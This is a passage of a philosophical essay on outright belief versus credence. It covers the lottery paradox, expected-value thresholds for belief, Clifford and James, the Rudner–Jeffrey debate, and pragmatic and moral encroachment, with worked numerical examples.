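According to MacFarlane, a person acting alone could manage with credences, but people also have to act together. They can't compare all their credences, but they can agree on a few facts and on what those facts support. Members of a hiring committee may have very different opinions of a candidate and still agree to appoint her because she is the most highly rated teacher. MacFarlane compares this to turning a painting into a grid of coloured squares that has less detail but that anyone can copy exactly.

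Suppose the ticket holder and her brother own the ticket together and have to agree on whether to accept the one-cent offer. If she argued for selling because the ticket will lose, he would answer that it might win. They could more easily agree that a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth more than a cent. If neither would treat "it will lose" as a fact to reason from, it is doubtful on MacFarlane's account that they believe it.

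If a ticket holder does believe that her ticket will lose, she seems to have a conclusive reason to sell it, yet it is rational for her to keep it. MacFarlane can accept this, because he denies that being rational consists in responding to reasons. He notes that a person's beliefs also seem to give her conclusive reason to believe their conjunction, although it may be very improbable. His answer to the argument from the ticket is consistent but uncomfortable, because it implies that she can rationally ignore what looks to her like a conclusive reason.

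His proposal also implies that animals have no beliefs. A dog can act rationally on its credences, but it doesn't give reasons or ask for them. Bain's thirsty animal would therefore run to the stream without believing there was water in it. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim that belief helps the animal find water.

### Deciding from beliefs

Ruth Weintraub argued in 2001 that outright belief has a useful function that credence doesn't serve. Some philosophers think the lottery paradox is no cause for concern, because outright belief should give way to credence and the paradox can't arise in terms of credence. On her view, the paradox still needs a solution, and she proposed one.

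Carter and colleagues try to keep belief at the centre of decision-making. They suggest that people have a range of attitudes, including suspecting, believing, being sure and being absolutely certain. All of these are correct only if what the person thinks is true, but stronger attitudes require better evidence. Belief is the weakest attitude that normally makes it rational to take something for granted. A person deciding what to do should therefore begin by asking which option she believes is best. Usually she can stop there, and she needs to consider her other attitudes only when an unlikely error could have serious consequences.

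The owner who can insure her car for ten dollars is in such a situation. She believes nobody will steal it, but she isn't sure enough to go without insurance. Carter and colleagues think she can often tell this from her other beliefs, such as that thieves have taken similar cars nearby. But they deny that a belief about the strength of her evidence could be her reason for buying insurance, because the policy pays if someone steals the car, not if her evidence is weak. Their view seems too strict, since most people would give "it might be stolen" as their reason.

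They admit that a person's beliefs don't record everything in her evidence, so an ideally rational person would need the other attitudes as well. But beliefs are enough for the ticket holder. She believes that the lottery has a million tickets, that the draw is fair and that the prize is $500,000, so she can work out that her ticket is worth 50 cents, whether or not she believes it will lose. Her credence of 0.999999 that it will lose also comes from these beliefs. She could be wrong about the lottery, but allowing for this would hardly ever change her answer. Even with a 10% chance that the organisers would never pay, the ticket would be worth 45 cents.

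## What the costs of false belief mean for epistemic norms

Forming an outright belief risks being wrong, whether or not the belief guides action, and suspending judgment avoids that risk. Some philosophers therefore treat believing as a bet on the truth and ask how good the odds must be to justify it.

### Belief as a bet

Suppose a true belief is worth *R*, a false one costs *W*, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. If a person's credence in *p* is *c*, the expected value of believing *p* is

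*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*

Believing is better than suspending judgment when this is above zero, which happens when *c* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). If *R* is 1 and *W* is 9, the threshold is 9/10:

| Credence | Expected value of believing | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 | Suspend judgment |
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | Neither |
| 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 | Believe |
| 0.999999 (the ticket will lose) | 0.999999 − 0.000009 = 0.99999 | Believe |

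The ticket holder should suspend judgment only if being wrong is at least 999,999 times as bad as being right is good.

Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2016) and Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* both derive this threshold from the aim of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. The result supports the threshold view and gives it an answer to the complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Someone who minds being wrong five times as much as she values being right should have a threshold of 5/6, or about 0.83. If she minds it only one and a half times as much, her threshold should be 0.6. One can still ask why she should have one ratio rather than the other, but Easwaran finds this question easier to think about than the choice of threshold.

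Most people would say that *W* should be larger than *R*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls epistemic conservatism. Dorst defends it with the example of a fair coin. If *R* were larger than *W*, a person could guarantee a net gain by believing both that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails.

The same scoring favours some sets of beliefs that can't all be true. In a lottery with three tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose is certain to be right twice and wrong once, so she scores 2*R* − *W*. If *W* is less than twice *R*, she does better than someone who suspends judgment about all three. With 1,000 tickets and the values in the table, she scores 999 − 9 = 990. Easwaran accepts this result and so gives up conjunction closure. According to Dorst, earlier philosophers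 who also weighed truth against error, including Isaac Levi, avoided the threshold view only because they required closure from the start.

### Which losses to count

Both derivations leave open what makes an error costly. Dorst lets the values of truth and error vary with the question a person is asking, just as exam questions can carry different marks. For example, a physicist cares whether black holes destroy information, while a detective looking for a murder weapon cares more about what a waste disposal unit can destroy.

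He illustrates this with a lottery in which Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets and 520 other people have one each. If *R* is 1 and *W* is 2, the threshold is 2/3, so an observer should suspend judgment about whether Steve will win. But if someone asks her who she thinks will win, she is expected to name someone, and naming the wrong person becomes a smaller fault. Once *W* falls to about 0.92, the threshold is just under 0.48, and she can say that she thinks Steve will win. If Steve had only five tickets and everyone else had one, *W* would have to fall to 1/199 of *R* for her to say this, and it would be more natural to answer, "I have no idea."

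These changes reflect what someone wants to find out, not the harm a mistake would do. Easwaran mentions that *R* and *W* might depend partly on a claim's practical importance, but he also reports the worry that this would abandon the idea that belief aims only at truth.

If *W* included every practical loss, the threshold for believing *p* could be as high as the threshold for acting on it. Weatherson's rule for when to act as if *p* has the same form as the rule for belief, but uses the practical loss and gain in place of *W* and *R*. For the one-cent offer, the loss is about fifty million times the gain, so a ticket holder who used that ratio for her beliefs would have to suspend judgment about whether her ticket will lose. If she counts only the badness of being wrong, she can believe it will lose and still refuse the offer.

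### Clifford's shipowner and James's general

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford argues that it is always morally wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs. The shipowner talks himself out of his doubts, sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford says that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

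Clifford considers the objection that only the shipowner's action was wrong, since he could have remained certain that his ship was sound and still had it inspected because so many lives depended on it. Clifford agrees that the shipowner had a duty to inspect the ship whatever he believed. But he thinks that a man with a strong belief about a question can't investigate it fairly, and that a belief with no influence on action isn't really a belief.

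The point about fairness is plausible when the owner would have to pay for the repairs. The other point doesn't rule out a cautious believer, since a belief can influence some actions but not others. The owner might plan the ship's next voyage on the assumption that it is sound and still pay for an inspection before this one.

William James replied to Clifford in his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896) that seeking truth and avoiding error are two different aims. A person could avoid every error by believing nothing, or miss no truths by believing everything. James compared Clifford's advice to that of a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. In the formula, Clifford makes *W* so much larger than *R* that the threshold is close to 1, while James thinks the right balance depends partly on a person's temperament.

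James allowed people to let their feelings decide a question only when the evidence could not settle it and they could not avoid or postpone an important choice. He also thought that believing something can help to make it true. A man who trusts that a new acquaintance likes him, for example, is more likely to be friendly and so to be liked.

### Belt buckles and medicines

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make moral judgments in doing science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. If mistakenly accepting the buckles is nine times as bad as correctly accepting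 them is good, a probability of 0.9 is enough. If the ratio for the drug is 9,999 to 1, the probability must be at least 0.9999.

Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable the evidence makes each hypothesis and leave others to decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. If a batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, the harm of being wrong about its safety depends on which group receives it, so there is no single standard for accepting that it is safe.

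Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey could say that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about that credence. But to calculate a probability, a scientist has to take some things for granted, such as that nobody mixed up the samples. She can give these assumptions probabilities as well, but she has to stop somewhere, for the same reason that Renzo could not put every possibility into his table.

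Levi proposed a different solution in 1960. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for a particular purpose. A chemist might accept that a drug is safe because the evidence meets the standards of her science, and still refuse to give it to patients before another test. For Levi, how serious an error is in accepting a hypothesis depends on truth and information, not on practical harms such as poisoning patients.

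The ticket holder would be following Levi's advice if she believed that her ticket would lose but kept it. His distinction is harder to maintain when a scientist announces what she has accepted, because other people may act on the announcement. That gives her a moral reason to be careful about what she publishes, but it doesn't follow that she should have suspended judgment in private.

### Better safe than sorry

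Biologists and psychologists have had a similar dispute about evolution. In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake has been much more harmful than another, natural selection favours minds that tend to make the less harmful one. Engineers likewise design smoke alarms to go off too often, because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm.

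Suppose a walker hears a rustle in the grass, which one time in twenty is a snake. Stepping back would be a loss of 1 for her, and a bite would be a loss of 100. If she stays where she is, her expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so she should step back. She should do so whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%.

She might step back because she believes there is a snake, a belief that would usually be false. Or she might have an accurate credence of 0.05 and step back because the risk isn't worth taking. Both walkers are equally safe, so the danger of snakes does not by itself favour the one with false beliefs. The difference matters when they have another decision to make. If they like to eat snake and a hunt takes an hour, the one who always believes there is a snake will waste the hour nineteen times out of twenty.

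Christopher Stephens examined this "better safe than sorry" argument in 2001 and concluded that natural selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in many circumstances, but not all. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in 2010 that error management theorists had not clearly separated biased beliefs from biased behaviour. An animal should behave cautiously when one kind of error does more harm than the other, but it can do that with accurate beliefs. Explaining biased beliefs requires a further reason why the animal couldn't simply adjust its behaviour. For example, a simple nervous system might register only "snake" or "no snake", and registering too many snakes would then be safer than registering too few.

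People can represent risks less crudely than this. The ticket holder can keep her ticket without exaggerating her chance of winning, just as the second walker steps back without believing there is a snake.

### What the evidence allows

Many philosophers nevertheless think that practical costs affect what a person should believe as well as what she should do. In the train cases, for example, they think the woman in a hurry to reach Foxboro should not believe the stranger. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment explain this by saying that she lacks epistemic justification. Defenders of reasons pragmatism say instead that the possible harm gives her a practical reason not to believe, in addition to any reasons her evidence provides.

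*A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip, 2025) sets out several difficulties for reasons pragmatism. People don't seem able to believe things for practical reasons. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you might look for a drug that would make you believe it, but you can't believe it just because of the money. It is also unclear how to weigh practical reasons against evidence. A person may choose either of two options when the practical reasons for them are equally strong, but Selim Berker argues that she must suspend judgment when the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong. And if the evidence requires a belief that practical reasons forbid, the two standards conflict.

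Quanbeck and Worsnip try to avoid these problems with a view they call permissivist pragmatism. They hold that the same evidence often permits either believing something or suspending judgment, and that practical costs can decide which to do. In their example, Liam and Noel are Manchester City supporters who have built a statistical model that gives their team a 0.9 chance of beating Norwich City, and both have a credence of 0.9 that their team will win. Liam is willing to risk an error and believes it will, while Noel is more cautious and suspends judgment, and neither seems to be making a mistake.

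The threshold formula helps explain why. Suppose Liam thinks being wrong is five times as bad as being right is good, and Noel thinks it is nineteen times as bad. Liam's threshold is then about 0.83 and Noel's is 0.95, so a credence of 0.9 is enough for Liam but not for Noel. If both ratios are reasonable, anyone with a credence between these thresholds may adopt either attitude. Quanbeck and Worsnip add that Liam could reasonably have been as cautious as Noel, so each of them has a choice given the evidence.

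On this view, the woman travelling to Foxboro has evidence that permits her to believe the stranger, but the possible damage to her career means that she ought to suspend judgment. The three views differ as follows:

| View | Does her evidence justify the belief? | Should she have it, all things considered? |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic encroachment | No, because so much is at stake | No |
| Reasons pragmatism, if the evidence allows only one attitude | Yes, and it requires the belief | No, so the standards conflict |
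| Permissivist pragmatism | Yes, but it also permits suspending judgment | No |

Quanbeck and Worsnip think people can choose what to believe in such cases, since someone who sees that the evidence leaves room for doubt can decide to look further before making up her mind. But she can decide to look further without suspending judgment, as Abby did when she looked up her terminal while believing it was Terminal 7.

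The lottery ticket is also difficult for this view. The holder's credence that she will lose is 0.999999, well above Noel's threshold, and her evidence may seem to require her to believe it. If she also ought not to believe it because of the one-cent offer, the conflict that Quanbeck and Worsnip hoped to avoid returns. They could reply that evidence never requires anyone to believe anything, as Mark Nelson maintains, or that she may believe she will lose as long as she doesn't sell the ticket, since their view doesn't require people to rely on everything they may believe.

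### Why a missed train counts and a bribe does not

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment usually hold that the bad consequences of relying on a false belief can affect whether the belief is justified, but that bribes and threats can't. Even a large bribe doesn't seem to make a belief epistemically justified. In 2021, Worsnip challenged them to explain the difference, and argued that none of the principles they had suggested separates the two kinds of consideration correctly.

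The formula suggests one way to separate them. A missed train is a loss only if the belief is false, so it could be part of *W*. A bribe arrives whether the belief is true or false, so it has to be a separate term. If *B* is the size of the bribe, the expected value of believing becomes

*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W* + *B*

With *R* at 1, *W* at 9 and *B* at 10, this is positive even when *c* is zero, so the bribe would make it worth believing something certainly false. But *B* seems to have nothing to do with epistemic justification. Sarzano's *In Defence of Moderate Pragmatism* answers Worsnip similarly, using Sarah Moss's distinction between the risks and the costs of believing.

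But some threats harm the believer only if the belief is false. In *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, Leary (2021) discusses a version of Pascal's wager, adapted from Worsnip, in which God sends people to heaven as long as they pray every night. A man who believes that God does not exist, and so doesn't pray, will go to hell if he is wrong. Like someone who misses a train, he suffers this harm only if his belief is false and he acts on it. If the risk of missing a train affects whether a belief is justified, the risk of hell should too. Matthew Benton accepts this conclusion, but most defenders of encroachment do not want to say that the threat of hell makes atheism epistemically unjustified.

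Leary draws the opposite conclusion, that neither harm affects epistemic justification. She responds to an argument by Mark Schroeder, who points out that some epistemic reasons to suspend judgment aren't evidence. If a patient's biopsy result will arrive tomorrow, she has a reason not to decide today whether she has cancer, although the pending result doesn't make cancer any more or less likely. Schroeder suggests that the harm a false belief might cause is an epistemic reason of the same kind.

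Leary replies with a case in which nothing is at stake. Someone has ordered paper towels she doesn't need yet, and the shop will soon email her to confirm the delivery date. She too has a reason to wait before believing they will come on Thursday, because waiting makes her less likely to be wrong. So the patient's epistemic reason to wait may be that better evidence is coming, while the seriousness of cancer gives her a practical reason as well.

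Leary also compares belief with other attitudes, such as admiration. In one example, Adima has every reason to think her boss is admirable. If she admires him, she will stay late to impress him, which could put her in danger if he secretly harasses women. That danger is a good reason to be wary of admiring him, but it doesn't make him any less admirable. Similarly, the importance of a woman's appointment may be a good reason for her not to believe that a train stops in Foxboro, without weakening her evidence that it does.

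### When a belief need not be acted on

The case for stricter standards when more is at stake often depends on a connection between believing something and relying on it. One version of the argument runs:

1. A person who believes *p* relies on *p*, or is disposed to.
2. So the harm of relying on *p* when it is false is a cost of falsely believing *p*.
3. A belief that would cost more if it were false needs stronger evidence to be epistemically justified.
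4. So a belief needs stronger evidence when relying on it would be more dangerous.

Unsettled beliefs cast doubt on the first step. If Abby is wrong about her terminal, she loses fifteen minutes only by going there without checking. That loss comes from relying on the belief, so it is not automatically a result of having it. Likewise, a ticket holder loses a chance of winning $500,000 by selling her ticket, not by believing that it will lose.

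How much this matters depends on how often a belief leads someone to take a risk that she would otherwise avoid. Let *r* be the chance of this and *L* the harm if the belief is then false. Counting practical harm, a false belief costs *W* + *rL*. If *R* is 1, *W* is 9 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold for belief is:

| Chance that believing leads to the risky act | Total cost of a false belief | Threshold |
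|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,009 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

The argument for stricter standards assumes that *r* is close to 1, but for a careful person like Abby it may be close to 0.

Quanbeck and Worsnip make a different objection, to the third step. Even if every believer relied on what she believed, the harm might only give her a practical reason against believing. It wouldn't follow that her evidence was no longer good enough. They also note that defenders of encroachment need some principle connecting justified belief with reliance to explain the train cases, while permissivist pragmatism is compatible with such a principle but doesn't need one.

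Defenders of stricter standards can reply that *r* is seldom zero. On Ross and Schroeder's account, a believer is disposed to rely on what she believes unless the danger is obvious, but many dangers aren't. A driver who believes that his brakes are sound may never think of testing them. This is a good reason to be careful about forming beliefs when being wrong is dangerous, and it supports Clifford's worry that belief makes people less willing to investigate. However, a driver who merely had a very high credence that his brakes were sound might be just as careless, so it is unclear that outright belief needs a special standard.

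Defenders of encroachment could also reply that the argument was only ever about full belief, the kind that closes a question. Perhaps full belief needs stronger evidence when more is at stake, and beliefs like Abby's don't. Fogal complains that people on both sides of these debates often say little about what they mean by belief. If some of them mean full belief and others mean whatever Abby reports to her driver, their disagreement may partly come from talking about different things. But defenders who make this reply give up the claim that high stakes raise the standard for ordinary belief.

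Third, one could drop the claim about psychology. A person might have a belief that she doesn't rely on, but a *justified* belief would still have to be one she is entitled to rely on. Abby's belief would then be unjustified, because she ought to check before acting on it. This is hard to accept, since she remembers her booking reasonably well and admits she might be wrong.

### Beliefs that wrong people

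None of this applies if some beliefs are morally costly in themselves. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder give the example of a man who has struggled with alcohol and been sober for eight months. At a reception, the visiting speaker spills wine on the man's sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells the wine, and he sees in her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. He may feel that she owes him an apology for what she believes, even if she says nothing and treats him kindly.

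Quanbeck and Worsnip adapt another case from Tamar Gendler. Andrew is at a formal wedding where the waiters and guests are dressed alike. He knows that nearly all the couple's friends are white and that most waiters in the city are Black. When he sees John, a Black man in a tuxedo, he concludes that John is a waiter and asks him for a drink, but John is a guest. Asking for the drink was insulting, but many people think that Andrew had already wronged John by believing that he was a waiter.

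Moral encroachment is the view that moral costs like these can make a belief epistemically unjustified. Basu and Schroeder support it by arguing that apologising for a justified belief would be inappropriate. If the wife should apologise, her belief can't have been justified.

Quanbeck and Worsnip reply that this is true only of beliefs that the evidence requires. The smell of wine permits the wife either to believe that her husband has been drinking or to suspend judgment, so she can fairly apologise for choosing the belief that wronged him. Andrew's credence should reflect the statistics, but they don't require him to form an outright belief about John. In both cases, a person can do what morality requires without ignoring any evidence.

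Whether a moral cost could work by raising the threshold for belief depends on whether true beliefs can wrong people. Schroeder holds that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false. The moral cost is then part of *W*. If *R* is 1 and the moral cost raises *W* from 9 to 19, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Basu holds that even a true belief can wrong someone. The moral cost, *K*, then applies whether the belief is true or false, and the threshold becomes (*W* + *K*)/(*R* + *W*). If *K* is larger than *R*, the threshold is above 1, so no evidence could make the belief worth having.

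That result fits the thought that a racist belief is wrong however much evidence a person has. But it makes the prohibition look moral rather than epistemic, as James Fritz's criticism of moral encroachment suggests. Requiring better evidence is an epistemic standard, whereas a ban that no evidence could lift seems to rest on reasons unrelated to whether the belief is true.

Sometimes morality seems to favour a belief. Quanbeck and Worsnip describe a friend who is starting a doctorate in a field where about one student in four never finishes. She is an average student for her field, and suspending judgment about whether she will finish may show too little faith in her. They think the evidence permits believing that she will, so friendship can require that belief. The case is different if a demon threatens to torture your family unless you believe that 2 + 2 = 5, because the evidence clearly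 forbids this belief. Lowering the threshold to allow it would mostly abandon the idea that justification depends on evidence. Permissivist pragmatism concerns only choices that the evidence leaves open, so it doesn't settle whether you ought to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 anyway.

Unsettled belief helps less with moral costs than with practical ones. Abby can avoid going to the wrong terminal by checking first. If the wife says, "I believe you've been drinking, but I'm not sure, so let me ask," she avoids accusing her husband unfairly, but he may still be hurt that she believes it. He might be almost as hurt if she said she had no belief either way but was 90% confident that he had been drinking. If so, her level of confidence is part of what wrongs him, and she could not put that right just by suspending judgment.
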